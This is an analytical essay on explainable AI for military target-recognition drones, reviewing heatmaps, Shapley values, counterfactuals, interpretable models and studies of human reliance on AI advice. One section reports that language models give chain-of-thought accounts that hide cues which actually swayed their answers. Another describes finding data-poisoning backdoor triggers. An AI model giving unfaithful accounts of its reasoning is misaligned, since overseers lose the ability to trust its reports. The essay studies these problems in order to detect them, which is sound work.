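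The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the tested methods fully passed and that some maps looked alike even when numerical measures showed differences. Researchers have since argued about the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a modified version, with several objects in each picture, that Guided Backpropagation passes. It also cites work that found common measures of faithfulness unreliable. Its own experiments are closer to the drone's task because they used programs that locate objects as well as name them. The explanations passed for one of these programs, EfficientDet-D0.

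A map that passes depends in some way on what the network learned, but it may still mark the wrong pixels. Engineers can check by covering the parts of the image that the map marks brightest and seeing whether the score falls further than when they cover the same number of pixels at random. As with any edited picture, though, the score may fall partly because the covered image looks strange.

### Shapley values

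Shapley values help when either the bread van's roof rack or the mud is enough to produce a high score. Suppose investigators edit the picture and get these scores for "military":

| Roof rack | Muddy ground | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.90 |
| No | Yes | 0.80 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.94 |

Removing either one alone lowers the score only a little, but removing both lowers it to 0.10.

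The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way of dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members, and researchers use it to divide a score among features. Each feature gets the average of what it adds, over every order in which the features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. With two features, both weights are ½:

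rack: ½ × (0.90 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.94 − 0.80) = 0.47

mud: ½ × (0.80 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.94 − 0.90) = 0.37

The two shares add up to 0.84, the difference between 0.94 and 0.10. Shapley values always add up this way, which is a large part of their appeal. But other divisions would also add up to 0.84, so the matching total isn't evidence that this division is right.

The explanation depends heavily on how the investigators remove a feature. Suppose they replace the mud with snow instead of tarmac. The van with a rack but no mud now scores 0.60, while the other three scores stay the same. The rack's share falls to 0.32 and the mud's rises to 0.52. The main cause appears to have changed from the rack to the mud, even though the network and the original picture are the same.

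The calculation also grows quickly. If engineers divide a picture into 20 patches, they have 2^20, or about a million, combinations to try, and calculating exact values for individual pixels is infeasible. Widely used software such as SHAP approximates the values, which adds another source of error. Engineers can test the results by deliberately planting a cause in a network and checking whether the method gives it the largest share.

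### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to the input that would reverse the output. Rudin's example is a rejected loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. For the drone, the explanation might be that the van would have scored below the threshold without its roof rack. This comes closer than a heatmap to explaining why the drone didn't do something else.

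Engineers can also check the explanation easily by editing the picture, running it through the network and seeing whether the label changes. If it does, the explanation is true for that picture, even if no one understands much about the network's weights.

The smallest change that reverses a label is usually useless as an explanation. For example, the invisible pixel changes that an attacker uses are mathematically a very good counterfactual. Engineers therefore have to restrict the search to changes that mean something to people, perhaps with an image generator that removes the rack from a van or repaints the van. But the generator may also change the shadows or the texture of the paint, and then the engineers can't be sure that removing the rack changed the label.

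One picture may have several counterfactuals. The model might classify the van as "civilian" if it had no rack, if it had a bakery's name on the side, or if it were on a city street. Rudin objects that the minimal change can differ from person to person, and that it doesn't help anyone take account of facts the model never received. For example, a commander may know that the army has been delivering ammunition in bread vans, but can't learn from a counterfactual how much that should change the score.

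### Features and circuits inside the network

A heatmap or a counterfactual applies to a single image. To learn how the network treats whole classes of images, researchers study what its internal units do.

One method, called TCAV, tests how a network responds to a concept that an engineer chooses, such as mud. The engineer runs 100 muddy pictures and 100 others through the network and records the values of the units in one layer. These values place each picture at a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a simple program finds the direction from the other pictures to the muddy ones. The engineer then takes pictures of military vehicles and calculates whether a small step in the muddy direction would raise each one's score for "military". If it would for 90 of 100 pictures, mud's TCAV score is 0.90. Repeating the process with random sets of pictures shows whether 0.90 is unusual.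 TCAV can reveal that the network generally treats mud as a sign of a military vehicle, but only if someone thinks to test for mud.

Researchers can also look for features without starting from a list of concepts. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second program to break the layer's activity into directions that each respond to something more specific. They then name each direction, for example "box on a roof", by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly. A circuit is a set of connected features that carry out a recognisable part of the calculation. In the drone, features for edges might feed a feature for boxes on roofs, which might raise the score for "military".

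Researchers test such an account by interfering with the network. Suppose they suppress the feature for boxes on roofs, and the van's score drops from 0.94 to 0.35 while the scores for tanks stay the same. That would be fairly good evidence that the feature caused the error. The engineers could then search a large collection of photographs for other civilian vehicles that activate the feature, and they might well find ambulances with equipment on their roofs. This would give the commander at least part of the answer he needs.

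A feature's name is still a guess from a limited number of pictures, and a feature that responds to roof boxes in all of them may respond to something else in fog. Suppressing one feature may also leave others that can do the same job, and explaining one circuit leaves the rest of the network unexplained. Wood distinguishes systems with too many interacting parts for anyone to follow in practice from systems that present a genuine barrier to understanding, and he gives deep neural networks as an example of the second group. People who study circuits in effect hope that patient work can move at least part of a network into the first group.

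Much of the recent work on circuits concerns language models, where a researcher can read the passages that activate a feature. In a drone's vision network, a feature may respond to a mixture of edges and textures that nobody has a word for. Success in explaining a language model is therefore only weak evidence that engineers could explain a weapon's vision system.

### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

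Researchers had used heatmaps to show that networks relied on shortcuts, such as snow in pictures of wolves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well such explanations work when people don't already suspect a particular shortcut.

The team planted shortcuts in networks that estimated age from X-rays of hands, assessed X-rays of knees or identified breeds of dog. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag to every picture of a child before puberty. To test a network, they took untagged pictures that it had put in other categories, added the tag, and counted how many moved to the "pre-puberty" category. A network counted as relying on the tag if more than 85 per cent moved, while a clean network, trained without the shortcut, had to stay below 10 per cent.

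Heatmaps worked reasonably well when the engineers knew about the tag and looked at tagged pictures. The team compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where identical maps score one and unrelated maps score close to zero. Four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays.

The maps also gave false positives. On the dog pictures, plain gradients scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for clean ones, so the maps marked the tag at least as clearly when the network didn't use it. An engineer who sees the drone's map highlight a number painted on a truck therefore can't conclude that the number affected the label. The engineer would have to edit the number out of the image and check whether the label changed.

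If engineers don't know about a shortcut, they may look only at pictures that lack it. For three of the four methods, the maps of untagged hand X-rays differed considerably from a clean network's maps, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But the engineers would have no clean network for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The team concluded that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. The methods struggled to detect a blurred background used as a shortcut, even when people knew about it. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps and could detect the tag, but only when someone tested for it.

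The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median for the faulty classifier was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each type of explanation, which was lower but not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. About half of the participants were probably less experienced than a weapons engineer would be, and they all had little reason to be careful about a dog classifier.

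Another paper from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. It notes that researchers had no agreed way to compare different kinds of explanation, and proposes one. The two papers disagree partly about how large a difference between explanations must be to count as detection. Neither paper tested military images.

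DARPA's programme had more success with a different kind of hidden fault. An enemy with access to the training pictures can poison them so that a trigger, such as a coloured patch, makes the finished classifier fail. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, by Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that helps a person find such triggers. The user alters pictures until the classifier fails, looks for a recurring pattern in the alterations, and pastes that pattern onto new pictures to confirm it. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated systems. Turek also reports that the exact trigger was not needed to make the classifier fail, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit the fault. Searching for a trigger is easier than searching for an unknown kind of shortcut, because the user knew in advance that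 a trigger might exist.

### Models that people can read

Rudin would rather avoid post-hoc explanations. She argues that they can never match a model perfectly, because an explanation that did would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model, like the rule about muddy ground. A counterfactual is a much narrower claim, and engineers can verify it by running the model on one picture. Rudin objects that such explanations leave too much out.

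Her alternative is an interpretable model. For pictures, she describes a network that learns prototypes, parts of training pictures that are typical of a class. The network compares parts of a new picture with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. In her example, it identifies a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers look like those of sparrows in its training pictures.

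Suppose the drone used such a network and compared the bread van with three military prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turret | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Tracks | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Camouflage paint | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The total for "military" is 3.6. If the total for "civilian" is 0.85, the usual formula turns the difference of 2.75 into a score of 0.94. An investigator could see that most of the score came from a part of the van that the network matched with a turret, and could look at that part and find that it was the roof rack. The investigator wouldn't need a separate method to estimate this, because these are the numbers the network added up.

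As with the checklist of tracks and turrets, though, the readable part depends on an opaque one. Ordinary neural network layers calculate the similarity of 0.7, and they might be comparing shapes or reacting to a shadow in both pictures. Engineers would have to test this by editing pictures, but the prototypes at least narrow down what needs explaining.

### Do readable models have to be less accurate?

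DARPA's explainable AI programme assumed that more accurate models are usually harder to explain. Its 2016 call for proposals included a chart with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, at the other. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, and points out that the chart's axes had no units and that it was not based on data. Turek's later version of the chart is labelled "notional".

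Rudin's evidence is good for structured data, which comes in tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and anyone can read the three rules in a few seconds. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team improved accuracy much more by reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. In such cases a readable model can end up more accurate than an opaque one.

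Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. A limited set of data often allows many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions. If there are enough of them, some are probably simple. She presents this as a theory and admits that the simple models may be hard to find.

The reasoning is less persuasive for pictures. A short rule about age can be accurate because age means something by itself, but no short rule about the colour of one pixel can identify a tank that may be anywhere in the picture. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a study by specialists from aviation, railways and car making, describe linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems with many dimensions, for which they list neural networks as effective. Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, a brief on military uses of explainable AI,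 also treats the trade-off between interpretability and performance as a central problem, though she warns against assuming that a higher-performing system makes more accurate or less biased decisions.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images and that interpretability is harder to define there. She argues that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy, and reports that prototype networks were approximately as accurate as the opaque networks from which researchers built them, though even a small difference could matter in a weapon. The prototype networks identified things like birds in clear photographs, so this result does not show whether they would work as well on small vehicles seen through smoke.

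Explanation methods can also make an opaque network more accurate. Turek describes Guided Zoom, which compares the evidence behind a label with the evidence the network used in training and corrects the label if the two don't match. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on types of aircraft, where it removed about one error in nine. The network remained opaque, so these results don't show how accurate a readable one would have been.

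Some military systems also work from tables and others from pictures. The drone's camera supplies only pixels. An air-defence computer, however, may receive an object's speed, height and heading, and a program that ranks targets may work from records with dates, locations and classifications. An army has good reason to try a readable model first for those two tasks.

Rudin considers a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version that she proposed in 2019, under which the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. According to the paper, opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. The burden of proof matters because it is hard to show that no such interpretable model exists. Rudin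 also suggests a milder rule, under which organisations would only have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were, and a weapons buyer could ask for such a report today.

### A language model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads to the answer. People find this the most natural form of explanation. But the model produces these steps in the same way as any other text, and they may leave out whatever determined the answer.

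Researchers can test this by deliberately introducing a cause. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) did so with models that handle both pictures and text. It used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, and added cues unrelated to distance. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint that the answer was (A) or asterisks around one option. Others were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object.

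Each question came in two versions, with the cue pointing to the right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. If a model got the first version right and the second wrong, the cue had probably changed its answer. The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4.1, check whether the written reasoning gave the cue as a reason for the answer. They counted the reasoning as unfaithful if it left out the cue or mentioned it only to dismiss it.

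Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers mentioned the cues much more often than other models, which effectively never did, even when a cue had a large effect on accuracy. But the reasoning models mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text. Text-only models given the same tests seldom mentioned subtle cues such as the order of the answers.

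Some of the unfaithful accounts contradicted themselves. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and further away than a door, then answered that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that monitors could treat such reversals as a warning that something unmentioned influenced the answer. This seems practical, since a program can look for contradictions without knowing the hidden cue, but it would miss false accounts that are consistent.

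The study is limited as evidence about weapons, partly because its pictures showed desks and pillows. GPT-4.1 may also have misjudged some of the accounts. OpenAI released only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so for that model the researchers were partly testing the summary. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may produce more complete accounts.

The vehicle-sorting drone produces no text, so its network has no stated reasoning to test. The findings matter more for decision-support systems that include a language model, as Maven does. If such a model's output stated that a van looked military because of its heavy suspension, an officer would have little assurance that the suspension, rather than the mud around it, had determined the classification. An army could also attach a language model to the drone to generate explanations of its network's labels. Those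 explanations would be post-hoc, and the second model might have no access to the first one's calculation.

### Pictures nobody has tried

None of these methods gives a complete account of what a network will do with inputs it has not seen. A heatmap, a set of Shapley values or a counterfactual applies to one picture. Researchers can average such results over thousands of pictures, but the average still describes only those pictures. Concepts and circuits are more general, but they describe only the parts of the network that researchers have examined, and researchers confirm them on the pictures they have.

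A picture of the size the drone uses consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of these pictures are meaningless noise, but the ones that could come from a real camera are still far too many to try. Nobody knows how to turn the network's weights into a shorter description that is always right.

Explanations can suggest which pictures to test next. If editing a picture or suppressing a feature suggests that the van's roof rack affected the label, engineers have a reason to photograph ambulances with equipment on their roofs and test the network on them. If the network labels 300 different ambulances without error in that test, the rule of three limits its likely error rate to about 1 per cent for similar ambulances in similar conditions.

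## Who needs an explanation, and does it help them?

Someone who has to act on one of the drone's labels may have only seconds to check whether an explanation is right, while engineers who photograph ambulances can spend weeks checking.

Suppose an army uses the vehicle-sorting drone for decision support, so its labels go to an operator's screen. The network gives a lorry a score of 0.91 for "military". The lorry is carrying flour, but it has a folding crane behind the cab that looks a little like part of a missile launcher. The operator has about 20 seconds before the lorry passes behind a hill. She accepts the label, a loitering munition destroys the lorry, and the driver dies.

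At least eight parties have reason to ask about that label. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Party | What they need to know | When | Useful form | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What in the picture raised the score, and which other vehicles have it | During development and after the mistake | Edited pictures, heatmaps, training data | Weeks |
| Tester | How often the network mislabels civilian lorries, by weather, angle and load | Before approval and after each retraining | Error rates, with the number of trials | Months |
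| Legal reviewer | Whether forces can direct attacks at military lorries alone, and under what limits | Before the army adopts the drone | Written summary of the tests and known failures | Weeks |
| Commander | Which civilian vehicles on this road might get a military label | Before the mission | Short list of weaknesses and limits on use | An hour |
| Operator | Whether to believe this label | While the lorry is in view | Label, score and perhaps a warning | 20 seconds |
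| Investigator or court | What the drone did, and what the operator and commander knew | After the attack | Stored pictures, software and screen recordings | Months |
| Ally | Whether the drone might mislabel its lorries | Before a joint operation | Error rates for its own vehicles | Days |
| People harmed | Who attacked the lorry and why, and whether it could happen again | As soon as possible | Plain account in their own language | No fixed limit |

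The operator can't read the tester's error rates in 20 seconds. A heatmap of the crane would be little use to the driver's family, who may care more about whether the drones overhead could do the same to his brother's lorry tomorrow.

Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) propose a practical test for the commander in *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast from the group Article 36. A weapon's users should be able to describe in advance the outside conditions that will make it apply force. They don't have to understand its code, just as people on a video call don't have to understand the software that connects them. For a landmine, the condition is a weight on top of it. For the drone, a commander might only be able to say that it picks out things that look like military vehicles, which Moyes does not consider a meaningful explanation.

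Test results could help the commander more than an explanation would. If he knew that the network labels 30 per cent of civilian lorries with cranes as military, he could keep the drone away from building sites. He still could not list everything that might trigger a military label.

### Roles and needs

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the audiences for explanations into six roles. The US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence sponsored the work. Creators build the system, operators use it directly, and executors make decisions based on what operators tell them. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person may have several roles.

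In one of their examples, a machine-learning system helps to recognise the person whom a military operation aims to kill or capture. The analysts are operators, the mission commander is the executor, and members of a later tribunal are examiners. The decision-subject is "the target, or agent identified as the target", which would include the lorry driver.

These roles need different kinds of information. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the reasons for a system's outputs from information about its inner workings and training data. Creators and examiners need both. A commander who doesn't operate the system mostly needs the reasons, and the people whose data went into it mostly need to know how the system used it.

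*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers, groups people by why they want an explanation. Developers want to find faults, and theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, a group in which the paper includes lawyers, journalists and politicians, want fairness and accountability. Users want help in deciding what to do and in justifying it afterwards. Developers and theorists care more about verification and tend to want to see how the model works. Users and ethicists care more about validation and are often better served by a post-hoc explanation, such as a set of similar examples.

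Preece and colleagues point out that AI products depend on users, but users write very little of the research on explanations. A similar gap caused trouble around 1980, when engineers built "expert systems" from written rules. These programs could print every step of their reasoning. Developers often found the printouts hard to interpret, and users found them largely unintelligible because the steps didn't match how experts in the subject reasoned. So a model can be open to inspection and still not help the person using it.

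Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start with what people hope to gain from an explanation and observe that it is often unclear how a given method is supposed to achieve this. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists their five groups as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Their approach suggests a different test for each row of the table. A heatmap that leads a developer to a faulty batch of training pictures passes the developer's test, even if it does not improve the operator's decisions.

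These lists should not be taken too literally. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for being too coarse and static, and for mixing up what people know with what they need. An auditor may want to examine individual errors as closely as a developer does, despite knowing much less about machine learning. One officer may be both operator and commander on a quiet night, then have no time during an attack to read an explanation that was useful an hour earlier.

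Holland Michel argues that how well operators understand a system depends on their workload, the interface, their experience and their trust in the system, as well as on the system itself. An explanation that works for a rested operator watching one drone may fail for a tired operator watching six, so designers would have to test it under both conditions.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that machine-learning engineers were the most common users of explanations in the organisations it studied, and that they used them to find out what a model had learned. Executives often wanted explainability too, but it sometimes became a formality. These findings fit Nathan Wood's claim that explanations serve designers more than users. The integrators whom Müller and colleagues describe could help close the gap between designers and users.

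### Conflicts between audiences

An army could simply write eight explanations, but giving one party what it needs may harm another.

The driver of another flour lorry would like to know that a crane raises the score, because taking his off could save his life. The enemy would like to know this too, because a launcher without a visible crane-like part might pass as civilian. Tomsett and colleagues mention that an enemy would want to learn how to avoid detection, but leave the resulting conflict between goals as an exercise for the reader. An army might reduce the conflict by fixing the network before it publishes the fault, but until then it has to choose between warning drivers and keeping the fault secret.

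Allies face a milder version of this problem. *Through a Glass, Darkly* distinguishes internal transparency, towards a military's own personnel, from external transparency, towards others. Militaries are more willing to accept internal transparency, and it is unclear how much they will share even with allies. The paper also warns that too much openness could help an attacker poison training data or interfere with a system.

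The Tornado crew in 2003 could have used a warning that Patriot's broad criteria could put a descending friendly aircraft at risk if its transponder failed. An army that won't share its drone's neural network could still test it on photographs of an ally's lorries and report the results. The ally would learn which of its vehicles were at risk, but it would have to hand over the photographs, and a very detailed report could reveal the network's weaknesses.

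Contractors also keep secrets. Tomsett and colleagues note that a system's owner ultimately decides how much to reveal to each role, and may limit what others see to protect its intellectual property. An army that wants its own testers to see the training images should put this in the contract.

More detailed explanations also take longer to use. Preece and colleagues warn that a detailed explanation may overwhelm its recipient, and cite a study of command-and-control decisions to support the point that more information does not necessarily improve performance. They also warn of confirmation bias, in which people notice what supports a conclusion they already favour. A heatmap that highlights the lorry's crane might well persuade the operator, since the crane is really there and resembles part of a launcher. A picture of a similar civilian lorry might make her doubt the label, but she would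 need time to compare the two.

Researchers call an account of the whole model global and an account of one output local, and the two can also conflict. Suppose the drone's network mislabels 2 per cent of civilian lorries overall but 30 per cent of those with cranes. A legal reviewer could accept the drone based on the 2 per cent rate, but an operator looking at a lorry with a crane needs the 30 per cent rate. A reviewer who knew that the crane raised this lorry's score would still not know how many lorries have cranes.

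A court may need both, and it also needs to know what people could see at the time. Otherwise it might blame the operator for ignoring a weakness that engineers discovered a month later. Tomsett and colleagues say that a system should store its explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly. Some methods use random sampling and may produce a slightly different heatmap each time, so it is safer to save the one that was on the screen.

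Preece and colleagues propose a single explanation with several layers, from which each person takes what they need. Their example is a program that recognises gorillas. One layer shows which pixels mattered, another labels them as gorilla features, and a third shows that the program does not mistake pictures of people for gorillas.

For the lorry, the third layer might contain civilian lorries with cranes that the network labelled correctly. If the engineers could not find any, that would be a useful warning. A shared package would also make it harder for a contractor to give the army and a court different explanations. But the operator would still have only 20 seconds, and someone would still have to decide who may open which layer.

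### Better decisions or more agreement?

People sometimes rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias. The Patriot crews, for example, had learned to trust their system and react quickly. People also sometimes reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it would do better than they would, which is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

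An explanation may make operators agree with the machine more often without making them more accurate. Suppose a network assigns one of two possible labels to each of 100 vehicles and gets 80 right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 72 of the 80 correct labels and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the correct labels and 12 of the wrong ones. Since rejecting a wrong label leaves only the right one, she identifies 84 vehicles correctly in both cases.

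| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| All labels accepted | 80 | 88 |
| Right decisions | 84 | 84 |

She accepts eight more labels, four correct and four wrong, so her overall accuracy stays the same, but she makes fewer mistakes by rejecting correct labels and more by accepting wrong ones. If the four wrong labels identify civilian lorries as military, the explanations have made the drone more dangerous to civilians.

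If the network is more accurate, and 95 of the 100 labels are correct, the same change in behaviour raises her correct decisions from about 89 to about 92. But she would get 95 by accepting every label, so the explanations may have helped only by making her a little less independent.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this pattern in earlier research. In one study they cite, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with an AI program's help, but the program alone scored 87.0 per cent.

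### An experiment with equally good partners

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers and removed those who failed a screening test. The rest either decided whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions.

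Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90 per cent, which they could not do by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time by themselves, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the answer. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding the explanation made no detectable difference on this task or the other two. Replacing the automatic highlighting with phrases that a person had chosen did not help significantly either, so crude highlighting is probably not the main reason the explanations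 failed to help.

The averages combine opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on the book reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that these participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

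Participants also valued some explanations more than the results justified. On the logic questions, 63 per cent rated the AI's help useful when it included arguments that varied with the AI's confidence, compared with 45 per cent when they saw only the confidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. An army that only asked its operators whether explanations were useful could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether they help.

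Judging beer reviews is very different from identifying a lorry on a road, and the participants had some advantages over a drone operator. They learned after each answer whether they had been right, which an operator may never find out. They also saw confidence scores that the researchers had adjusted to match the AI's real error rate on similar reviews. Scores from the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program would have been a much worse guide. The finding that confidence scores work as well as explanations therefore holds only where the scores can be trusted.

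### When people and AI work together

The wider evidence on people working with AI is also mixed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 measured effects from over 100 experiments. On average, human–AI teams did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

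This is a demanding comparison, because people can do better with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. The people who looked for fake hotel reviews did far better with the AI's help, but not as well as the AI by itself. Working together improved performance when people were better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters for the drone.

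In clear air, the network may label vehicles more accurately than the operator, in which case many of her corrections will be mistakes. In smoke, she may be more accurate. To use the drone well, she has to know which of them is more reliable at that moment, and she may not be able to tell from the network's score. An explanation would be valuable if it helped her work this out. Bansal and colleagues hoped explanations would help people in this way, but did not find that they did.

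### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Two experiments come closer to a military task, but both tested advice given without explanations. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants practised five times, then saw ten pictures for seven or ten seconds each, with some of the aircraft's features hidden.

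After most answers, the participants received advice and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI program or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them cautious. If so, a short introductory course could make operators more likely to accept bad advice. The experiment didn't test this, because it compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

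Changing an answer also doesn't by itself show automation bias. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Suppose an operator is right with probability h and an adviser with probability a, independently of each other. If they disagree about a vehicle with only two possible labels, one of them must be right. The probability that it is the adviser is

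a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

How much an operator should trust the drone depends on her own skill as well as the drone's. If an adviser is right 84 per cent of the time and the operator is right 52 per cent of the time, the adviser is right in 83 per cent of their disagreements, so she should change her answer when they disagree. That figure falls to 61 per cent for an operator who is right 77 per cent of the time. It falls to 37 per cent for one who is right 90 per cent of the time, so she should keep her own answer.

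### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public. The paper's summary statistics give the rates as 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but its discussion gives them as 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. In both cases, the cadets' rate was roughly three-fifths of the public's.

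The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent of the time when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI program made no significant difference. The public reacted almost equally to all the advisers. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated than the public's, meaning closer to what the AI deserved, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

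The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so by the formula above they had less reason to change their minds. They were also more often male, knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

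In this experiment, the tested advisers should have been no more accurate than the untested ones, because the researchers chose at random which advice was right. The cadets' preference for tested advisers was sensible, but it could not have improved their answers much. In real use, a test record is informative as long as the conditions resemble those of the test. An operator who knew only that the drone had passed "extensive testing" might trust it most in a valley full of cranes, a setting the testers had never seen.

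Kahn and colleagues describe research on automation bias among military personnel as limited. Their cadets were future officers looking at still pictures, and neither they nor the participants from the public had to justify killing anyone. The experiments also put everyone in the operator's position, so they show little about whether an explanation would help a commander, a legal reviewer or the driver's family.

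### Designs against over-reliance

Bansal and colleagues tried to make people more sceptical when the AI was unsure. Their program always explained the AI's chosen answer, and when the AI's confidence was low, it also highlighted evidence for the other answer. They divided each set of 50 reviews at the median confidence, and seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell in the less confident half.

Participants agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as the designers had intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When they doubted the AI's answer, they still had to find the right one. The design gave no warning about the eighth mistake, which the AI had made with high confidence. The flour lorry's score of 0.91 on the drone's screen might also count as high confidence, in which case the operator would see only evidence for "military".

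Operators could instead label the vehicle themselves before they see the network's answer. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether the order matters. Labeling first does at least record what the operator thought before the machine could influence her, but it uses part of her 20 seconds and gives up some of the speed for which the army bought the drone.

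Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Romeo and Conti, say the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the lorry, an independent check might be a second camera angle or a call to a patrol near the road, which might see the sacks of flour. The operator can use either check without understanding the network.

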